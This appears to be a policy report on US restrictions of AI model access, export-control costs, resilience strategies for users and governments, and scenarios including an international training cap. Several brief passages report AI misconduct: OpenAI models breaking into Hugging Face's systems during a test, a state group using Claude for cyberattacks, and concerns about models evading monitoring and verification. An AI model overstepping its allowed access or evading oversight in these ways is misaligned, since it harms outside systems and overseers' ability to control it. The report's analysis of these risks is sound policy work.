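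**A self-hosted open-weight model** gives the most protection against an order to a developer or cloud company, but it needs a lot of hardware, and Chinese models and chips can carry legal risks. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, about three times as much as Kimi K2.6's, so they need at least 19 H100s. In practice that means three servers, compared with one for Kimi K2.6. Storing each weight in half the space would reduce that to two servers, perhaps with some loss of quality.

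The insurer could make better use of these servers by running routine summaries on them every day. Its staff would then know how to operate the model and, in an emergency, could postpone the summaries to make room for urgent claims. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was already running an open-weight model in June.

**Reserved compute** protects a company from other customers' demand. Amazon sells dedicated capacity on some models in return for a long-term commitment, but AWS does not list this option for Fable 5. Reserved capacity on Fable 5 would not have helped in June, because Amazon removed the model for everyone. Reserving capacity on the fallback model would be more useful, since other customers might all be switching to it at once. But if the insurer paid all year for enough spare capacity to handle all its claims and used it for 18 days, each day of use would cost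 about 20 times the normal price. Reserving enough for the most urgent tenth of its claims would cost much less.

**Contract terms** mostly determine who pays when a service is suspended. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most agreements with AI providers let them suspend a service to comply with regulations. Gartner adds that most were not written with a government suspension in mind. So the supplier is probably excused, but the contract may not settle whether the customer gets a refund or can leave. A customer could ask for a refund of prepaid fees, notice of a suspension as soon as the law allows, continued access to its own data and prompts, and a fixed price for a named fallback service. It should also ask for the right to end the contract if a suspension lasts more than, say, 30 days.

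A few customers might negotiate ways to keep access under an order that restricts it by nationality. Forrester expects that providers may have to collect citizenship details, and Steptoe, a law firm, says international firms may sort staff's access to AI tools by citizenship instead of role. Sorting access this way would not help the German insurer, which has almost no American employees, so a fallback would serve it better.

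## Economic costs and the search for other suppliers

When the United States blocks a sale of AI chips, the chip maker loses money first. The owner of the data centre that would have housed the chips then loses rent, and the bank that lent against that rent may not be fully repaid. When the government orders a developer to withdraw a model, the first people affected are users, who lose access within hours. Economists have measured the losses of chip makers and other exporters in some detail, but nobody has done the same for users.

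### Chip makers and other exporters

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which BIS put Chinese companies on its restricted lists. They identified 156 American companies that were supplying these Chinese companies between 2010 and 2022, and compared them with similar American exporters whose Chinese customers were not on the lists.

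In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% further than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion. These are not annual costs, because share prices reflect investors' estimates of all future profits. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group, but their investment did not fall significantly. Banks also charged them more for loans and gave them less time to repay.

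The suppliers lost more than the sales BIS had restricted, because they also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, possibly fearing that those customers would resell the goods. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies did better, because they signed up new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing foreign ones.

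A Census Bureau study, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), found similar side effects from the American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

Foreign competitors can gain from American controls. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper for the European Commission, compared monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products from 2017 to 2024. The controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have. Over the same period, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year, and the European Union's more than doubled. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, because China was subsidising new chip factories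 and its companies had reason to stockpile before controls tightened further.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls, estimates in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year if they could sell nothing to China. No American rule has cut off the chip trade completely. The companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so ITIF assumes they would cut research spending by the same share of the lost sales, or about $14 billion. If the United States blocked only sales to listed companies, ITIF estimates that American chip companies would lose about $8 billion in sales and cut research spending by about $1 billion.

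There is little sign so far that the controls have reduced research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, looked at research spending, patents and executives' statements at 30 leading chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. This is compatible with the New York study, in which suppliers cut jobs but not investment.

None of these estimates fits Nvidia in 2026 very well. The New York study covers suppliers that could not find other buyers, whereas Nvidia's customers want more chips than it can make. If Nvidia can sell a chip intended for China to an American cloud company instead, it loses only the difference in price. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China, which is why blocking its export led to a $4.5 billion charge.

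### Data-centre owners and their lenders

The November 2026 rule on rented chips can hurt a data centre's lenders even if they have never dealt with a Chinese company. Dechert advises lenders to check how much a project depends on particular customers and licences, because a delayed licence can affect the project's revenue, its debt payments and the value of the assets securing the loan.

Take the Johor data centre with 2,400 H100s, 1,000 of which a Chinese developer's subsidiary rents. Suppose that each year, each chip earns $20,000, the site costs $14 million to run and the owner must pay its bank $25 million. Loan contracts usually include covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep in addition to making its payments. In this example, the owner promises that income after running costs will be at least 1.2 times the payments due. The table assumes that any chips the tenant gives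 up stay unrented and that running costs don't change.

| Outcome | Annual revenue | Income after running costs | Income divided by payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant keeps 1,000 chips | $48.0 million | $34.0 million | 1.36 |
| Tenant keeps 757 chips, so no licence is needed | $43.1 million | $29.1 million | 1.17 |
| Tenant leaves | $28.0 million | $14.0 million | 0.56 |

If the owner cuts the tenant to 757 chips, it complies with the export rule and can still pay the bank, but it breaks its loan covenant. The bank could then demand a higher interest rate or early repayment. If the tenant leaves, the owner's income covers only about half the loan payments.

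The outcome depends mainly on how quickly the owner finds another customer. All 1,000 chips could go unrented for a little over two months before the year's income fell below the level the covenant requires, and for about five months before it no longer covered the payments. Computing power is scarce, so a data centre with ordinary contracts could probably find a customer in that time. An owner that built the site around one Chinese company's needs might take longer.

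The chips that secure the bank's loan also become harder to sell. Dechert notes that the new licence requirement covers transfers within Malaysia as well as imports. If the bank seized the chips and sold them to another Malaysian company, the sale would probably need a licence. A company with an American parent could buy them without a licence, but it might offer less if it knew it had this advantage. When the loan comes due, a new lender will consider the same risks before refinancing it. Dechert suggests that lenders ask to be told whenever a data centre's customers or their owners change.

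### Model developers

A developer that withdraws a model still has to pay for the computing power it has reserved, but it can use the chips for other models. The direct loss from a short interruption is therefore small. Amazon plans to offer Fable 5 for at least a year, so the 18 days offline were at most about 5% of that time. Anthropic's revenue growth recovered soon afterwards.

Future sales are a bigger concern. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to sell allies packages of American chips, software and models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that the June order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). An industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off.

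James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, expects the damage to last, because European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. The revenue figures don't support this so far, but any effect on revenue would be delayed, because a government that has signed a three-year contract can lose confidence in a supplier long before it stops paying.

### What a cut-off costs a user

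A company can estimate its own loss with a simple formula:

$$C = V \times s \times g \times d + K$$

*V* is the value of the work done each day, *s* is the share of it that depends on the model, and *g* is how far the substitute falls short, from 0 if it is just as good to 1 if there is none. *d* is the number of days without the model, and *K* is the cost of switching.

Suppose the German insurer's claims department does work worth €200,000 a day, 30% of which depends on Fable 5. The substitute does that part 25% less well, the model is offline for 18 days, and engineers and testers cost €60,000. The loss is

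$$200{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.25 \times 18 + 60{,}000 = €330{,}000$$

A given percentage change in any of the first four inputs has the same effect on the result, but the inputs differ in how uncertain they are. In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay the same.

| Input | Low and high values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of daily work | €150,000 to €250,000 | €263,000 to €398,000 |
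| Share that depends on the model | 10% to 50% | €150,000 to €510,000 |
| Shortfall of the substitute | 5% to 100% | €114,000 to €1.14 million |
| Days without the model | 2 to 90 | €90,000 to €1.41 million |
| Switching cost | €20,000 to €150,000 | €290,000 to €420,000 |

The length of the cut-off affects the loss most, and the insurer cannot control it. The quality of the substitute comes second, and the insurer can make the length matter much less by choosing a good one. With a shortfall of 5%, a 90-day cut-off would cost €330,000, the same as 18 days with the weaker substitute. If the insurer had nothing ready and needed 20 days to test a replacement before using it for the other 70, it would lose about €1.47 million. Testing the replacement in advance would save about €1.1 million over the 90 days.

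The formula can overstate the loss, because staff may catch up on some of the work later. It can also understate the loss, because it leaves out penalties for late payment and customers who go elsewhere. A government cannot find the national cost by adding up such losses, because the country as a whole may lose little if the insurer loses a customer to a competitor that still has its model.

### Benefits that are hard to price

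Governments accept these costs because they expect the restrictions to deny rivals some capability or prevent misuse. As one measure of the capability denied, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the 2025 controls held the chips China could legally buy to a level that Nvidia passed in 2020, or in 2024 if one counts a later relaxation. The estimate assumes that the controls work and that no other supplier fills the gap, but smuggling and Huawei's chips make both assumptions doubtful.

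Estimating the monetary value of a gap in chips is much harder, because it would require knowing what China would have done with better chips and what that would have cost the United States. The benefit also shrinks with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that a rival can't train today would take an eighth of the computing power in two years.

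Preventing misuse was part of the case for the June 2026 order. American officials suspected that groups in China could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back*. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

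Lewis thinks the order denied China very little. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to America's, and China says it has programmes that find software weaknesses as Mythos does. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by the British and American governments in July, which suggest that the best American models were still well ahead of published Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not take full control of a browser component in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. The tests also can't show what Chinese agencies keep secret.

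Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and might prevent an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. To break even, it must lower the chance of that attack by two percentage points. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened. The benefit is also reduced by the attacks that defenders would have stopped with the same model.

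Crosignani and colleagues measure only the losses to companies in the country that imposes the restrictions. They cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on chips could make that country better off even though its companies lose sales.

### The reaction at the G7

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, days after the June order. At a lunch on 17 June with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned that if the United States "from one day ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products, the National Law Review reports. According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), he welcomed the recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation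 failed.

Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". The European Commission complained mainly that Washington had treated allies like everyone else. The order came as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

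Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries can build either on American models that they might lose at any time or on slightly weaker domestic and open models, mostly Chinese. He thinks many may accept the weaker models, and that this could split the world's AI market and slow growth.

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, warned in July that ad hoc American controls could help China. Drawing on its analysis, Woodward and Rogoyski also warn about the Chinese alternative, because Beijing could stop its companies publishing new models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

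### Four ways to depend less on one government

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is on course to train leading models independently. They instead recommend a layered strategy of several cheaper measures, so that if one fails, others can compensate. Four of these measures concern access to models and computing power.

Allies could seek guarantees of access by asking Washington to publish its criteria for restrictions, consult them in advance and exempt them where possible. This costs little money, but the United States may want something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington.

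At the G7, Macron explored a version of this in which "trusted partners" would get access to the most advanced models. He discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). But a promise from Anthropic could not bind the Commerce Department. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind also proposed an American-led coalition on AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* points out that Washington's readiness to act alone could undermine such a coalition.

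Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally for decades, built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

A government can buy chips and run models for its most important services itself. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, $100 million buys 2,000 to 3,300 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so the government could run 30 to 50 copies. That might be enough for a tax office and several hospitals, but not for a country's businesses.

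The chips would almost certainly be American designs, so an American ban on new sales would stop the government from adding more. The November 2026 rule does not prevent a German ministry from buying chips for its own use.

Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, but a country still needs a supplier for the original model. According to the National Law Review, the Emirates built their K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore also moved its national model to a Qwen base. American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model.

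Washington could make this option less useful by restricting Chinese models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights on their own computers. When reports in July suggested that Washington might impose such restrictions, an association of start-ups and a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia defended open models.

Countries that can't afford much computing power alone can buy it together. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, five would cost $15 billion to $25 billion to build. Together they would have about 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single SpaceXAI site in the United States. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

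Five gigafactories could still serve many users, because running a model takes far less computing power than training a leading one. The members would have to agree in advance on who gets priority in a shortage. Bertuzzi reports that European governments still disagree about how much to spend on reducing their dependence.

| Measure | Approximate cost | After an order like the one in June 2026 | After a ban on new American chips |
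|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Mostly political concessions | Works if Washington keeps its promise | Works only if it covers chips |
| Domestic inference | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps running models held locally | Keeps running but can't grow |
| Open-weight model | Under $10 million to adapt one | Keeps running, with weaker results on some tasks | Keeps running on existing chips |
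| Shared regional capacity | $15 billion to $25 billion for five sites | Keeps running models held locally | Keeps running but can't grow |

A country needs both domestic chips and open-weight models to replace a hosted American model, so the two are worth much more together than separately. A small country could start with one modest cluster and a tested copy of an open-weight model, and join a regional scheme later.

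Many national AI projects are less independent than their names suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, in which about 70% of the projects have a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners are American and therefore subject to US government orders.

Britain, a richer country, has committed £2 billion to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski regard Britain's remaining exposure as mainly diplomatic, because British spending cannot guarantee access to American models. They think better basic computer security would almost certainly protect countries with little money more today than training a national model would.

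## Four scenarios of restricted access

The June 2026 order made a three-day-old model unavailable for 18 days and did not restrict any other supplier. Other events could restrict access much more. The four scenarios below are hypothetical, and their events, dates and company figures are assumptions unless the text names a source or refers to a real case.

### A model that hospitals and banks have used for a year

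In this scenario, hospitals, banks and software companies have spent a year building one hosted American model into their work. Researchers find a jailbreak that unlocks advanced hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department sends the developer an is-informed letter requiring a licence for all foreign access. The developer can't check users' nationality, so it switches the model off for everyone that evening. The restriction lasts six months.

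In the first 24 hours, applications with a fallback model switch to it and the rest return errors. A hospital's 200 doctors lose the software that drafts their notes. If it saved each of them half an hour a day, the hospital loses 100 hours of doctors' time daily. Patients still get treated, but appointments run late or doctors write notes in the evening. When a software company's product relies on the model, the product also fails for its customers, some of whom did not know they depended on the model.

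The first month is hardest for organisations whose work piles up. Suppose a bank loses a model that checked 10,000 possible frauds a day, and its staff can check 4,000 a day by hand. If the bank needs 20 days to test a replacement, the backlog grows by 6,000 cases a day and reaches 120,000. Once the replacement takes over new cases, staff can clear the backlog at 4,000 a day, which takes another 30 days. The bank is therefore behind for 50 days after going 20 days without a model. If it had switched to a tested fallback within two hours, the backlog would have been about 500 cases, which staff could have cleared within a day.

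By the end of the year, many customers have switched permanently, because they have already paid to test a replacement. Medical products may take longest, because the manufacturer of a regulated device may need the regulator's approval to use a different model. But a year-old model may be due for replacement soon anyway. Some customers would already have been testing a successor, and the order would only make them switch sooner.

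Organisations without a tested fallback lose the most, both in the United States and abroad. The Commerce Department could restore their service by exempting named hospitals and banks, as it did for some Mythos 5 users after two weeks, or by lifting the order once the developer has blocked the jailbreak.

The outcome depends most on how many models the letter covers. By then the developer would probably have a newer model that was at least as good at hacking. If officials feared that ability rather than one jailbreak, they would restrict the newer model too, and perhaps other American developers' models. Customers would then have to use older, weaker models.

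### The United States and China both restrict foreign access

Each government fears that the other could use AI models to attack its networks. MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026) that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. Chinese authorities had also told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws in them allowed American surveillance. China's October draft is much more open, since it exempts access over the internet and promises automatic licences for publishing weights. Beijing would have to reverse both policies for this scenario to happen.

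In this scenario, after a serious cyberattack, Washington uses is-informed letters to require licences for foreign access to every leading American model. A week later, Beijing uses its own export law to stop Chinese developers from serving foreigners or publishing new weights. Americans keep their service because American providers can by now separate foreign customers from American ones.

Within 24 hours of the American letters, the German insurer's Claude assistant stops working. If the insurer has its own copy of Kimi K2.6 in Frankfurt, that copy keeps working even after Beijing's order. So does a European cloud company's copy of the same model.

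In the first month, everyone else looks for chips to run such copies. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, on Epoch AI's figures. Assume that serving customers takes 40% of the world total, that half of this is for people outside the two countries, and that an open-weight model needs as much compute per answer as the model it replaces. Those people then need 20% of the world's compute. If every chip outside the two countries worked for them, it would cover

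$$\frac{18}{20} = 90\%$$

of their use. But American companies run about half of foreign data-centre capacity, measured by investment. If Washington barred them from helping, the remaining chips would cover only about 47%:

$$\frac{18 \times 0.52}{20} \approx 47\%$$

In practice the share would be lower, because many of those chips are already doing other work.

The remaining open-weight models would be out of date after a year. If nobody published a better one in that time and the leading closed models kept advancing at the same pace, the gap between open and closed models would grow from four months to 16. New models from Mistral, or American open-weight models that the US government exempted, would narrow the gap.

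People outside both countries lose the most, especially those who use only hosted models. Chinese researchers would also lose access to the American models that, according to MacCarthy, many of them use through foreign intermediaries.

American companies could be affected too if Washington also banned Chinese models in the United States. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and that Perplexity, Cursor, DoorDash and the legal-technology firm Harvey also use Chinese models. He cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who suggests that an executive order could rely on emergency powers, supply-chain rules or federal contracts, or could cover only critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses.

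MacCarthy's solution is to test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, against common standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud companies and download sites would host foreign open-weight models only if they had passed. This would help if the governments' main worry was unsafe models. It would do less to reassure the US government that Chinese agencies would not misuse an American model, because a model that passes a safety test can still be useful to an enemy.

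The most important assumption is that people can keep using published weights on American-owned chips abroad. If they can, most users could eventually get a weaker service. Without the chips, more than half of their requests would go unanswered.

### A two-week regional power shortage

In this scenario, a winter storm damages gas pipelines and power plants and leaves a region short of electricity for 14 days. The grid operator uses its curtailment rules to make data centres cut their demand, and a federal emergency order lets it call on their backup generators. A 14-day shortage would be exceptionally long. When a storm hit Texas in February 2021, the forced power cuts lasted about three days.

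The 100-megawatt site described earlier uses 60 megawatts to answer up to 1,000 requests a second and 40 megawatts for training. At the busiest time, users send 800 requests a second, which take 48 megawatts to answer. If the operator pauses training and switches off spare chips, the site can therefore lose 52% of its power before the operator has to refuse any requests.

| Cut in grid power | Power left | Requests refused at the busiest time, without generators |
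|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 MW | None |
| 50% | 50 MW | None |
| 70% | 30 MW | 300 of 800 |
| 100% | None | All 800 |

Users notice nothing in the first 24 hours, even if the site loses all grid power, provided its generators start. Refuelling becomes difficult later in the week. If the site stores about 1.3 million litres of diesel, it can run at full power for 48 hours, or for just over four days if it pauses training and generates only the 48 megawatts it needs for users. After that it needs about 310,000 litres a day, or about ten 30,000-litre tankers. Twenty such sites would need more than 200 tankers a day, on icy roads, while hospitals were also ordering diesel.

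Power returns on day 15, so the site is working normally by the end of the first month. The training run is two weeks late, about a sixth of a 90-day run. Over the year, users may get the next model two weeks later than planned, and regulators may require data centres to keep more fuel or build their own power plants.

Customers lose service mainly if their provider has no spare capacity elsewhere or their contracts require their data to stay in the region. Grid power, fuel deliveries or chips in another region would restore service. The result depends most on how much grid power the site keeps. With 48 megawatts, the site could serve everyone for the full two weeks without a generator, but with none it would depend on fuel deliveries from day five.

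### Proposals to limit training or capability

Governments could also agree to stop developers from training more capable models. Recent proposals differ widely in what they would limit and who would enforce it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability. The limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the criteria for the first would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not quantify the limits or say who would enforce them. Separately, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier AI development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future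 we want*.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. It is calculated as

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where *L*, the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures although they help competitors, because he thought shared standards were more urgent, according to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

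Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability.

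| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. He would also measure models' abilities once all training is finished, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

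A limit on the number of training operations has a similar weakness. The American control on weights set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and China's October draft includes the same figure. IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, so a cap at that level would not have covered them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants national laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a pause but proposes "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day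 wait and has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January.

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The aims do not include a cap on training. Even so, agreement may be hard to reach. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

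The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty to be led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored site.

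### A treaty caps training

In this scenario, the United States, China and most other countries adopt this draft after a serious AI accident. Each country needs a national law to carry it out. Export controls would not be enough in the United States, because they do not directly stop an American company from training a model there for Americans.

In the first 24 hours, developers stop their large training runs. Users notice nothing, because the weights of existing models still work and the chips that serve users keep running. Scher and colleagues intend for new training to stop while people continue to use current AI. Service could even improve, because developers could serve users with chips they no longer needed for training.

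Interruptions could begin in the first month, when inspectors start to locate and check chips. Inspectors need to find nearly all the chips. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 2,900, or 1% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China, could reach it in four days.

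Moving chips to monitored sites is the most obvious threat to a running service. The German insurer can leave its chips in place if it runs Kimi K2.6 on one server with eight H100s, but must move them if it runs GLM-5.2 on three servers with 24. A larger provider can avoid an interruption by moving in stages. If its chips can handle 1,000 requests a second and users send at most 800, it can take a tenth of the chips offline at a time and still answer every request. If inspectors insist on moving all the chips in one week, the service closes for that week unless the provider can rent others.

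Checks on chips that stay in place could also disrupt AI services. Inspectors would have to distinguish serving users from training, which can look alike because reinforcement learning also involves generating large numbers of answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses using software to classify what a chip is doing and limiting the connections between chips. Tight limits could slow a large model that is spread across a whole rack, even when it is only serving users.

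By the end of the first year, users still have their old models but no better ones. Developers and their investors lose most, along with customers who were waiting for a particular upgrade. Retraining an existing model, even to fix a fault, might need approval. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that, each year, better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability to a third. If that continued despite the treaty, after two years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that once took 9 × 10^24, more than twice what R1 needed. They therefore consider restrictions on research necessary.

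A service that stopped for an inspection or a move could restart immediately afterwards. Training might not resume for decades, because the draft suggests waiting until researchers have had years of success in solving safety problems.

The biggest assumption is that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Scher and colleagues say that if developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as new training. They wrote this in 2025, before Mythos 5 and other much more capable models existed. If governments judged one of those models too dangerous, the treaty would restrict its use, and users could lose access to it on the first day.

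### The case for a cap and the objections

Supporters argue that developers do not understand their models well enough to keep making them more capable. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers cannot set a model's goals directly through training, and that nobody can reliably explain why a model made a particular choice. They say many experts put the chance of advances in AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The figure is a matter of judgement, but they argue that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks.

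Concern has since spread. Britain's AI Security Institute says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at leading AI companies asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

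Some supporters consider the companies' own proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI as saying that Amodei's plan would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project warn that approving models one by one could mean endorsing dangerous work, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

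Amodei objects that a pause would deprive people of great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The second objection is strongest if the United States pauses alone. Scher and colleagues agree that a unilateral pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so their treaty includes China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered everyone. If he would, he disagrees with the treaty's supporters mainly about whether it could be enforced.

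Enforcement is the treaty's weakest point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat. Inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse their powers to track chips and researchers, but they think it would be worse if a handful of people controlled superintelligence. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

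A cap may also fail to address some near-term risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's decision to weaken the safeguards and its failure to isolate the test properly. They think much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain models. A ban on new training would leave existing models running, so governments would still need rules for how companies test and use them.
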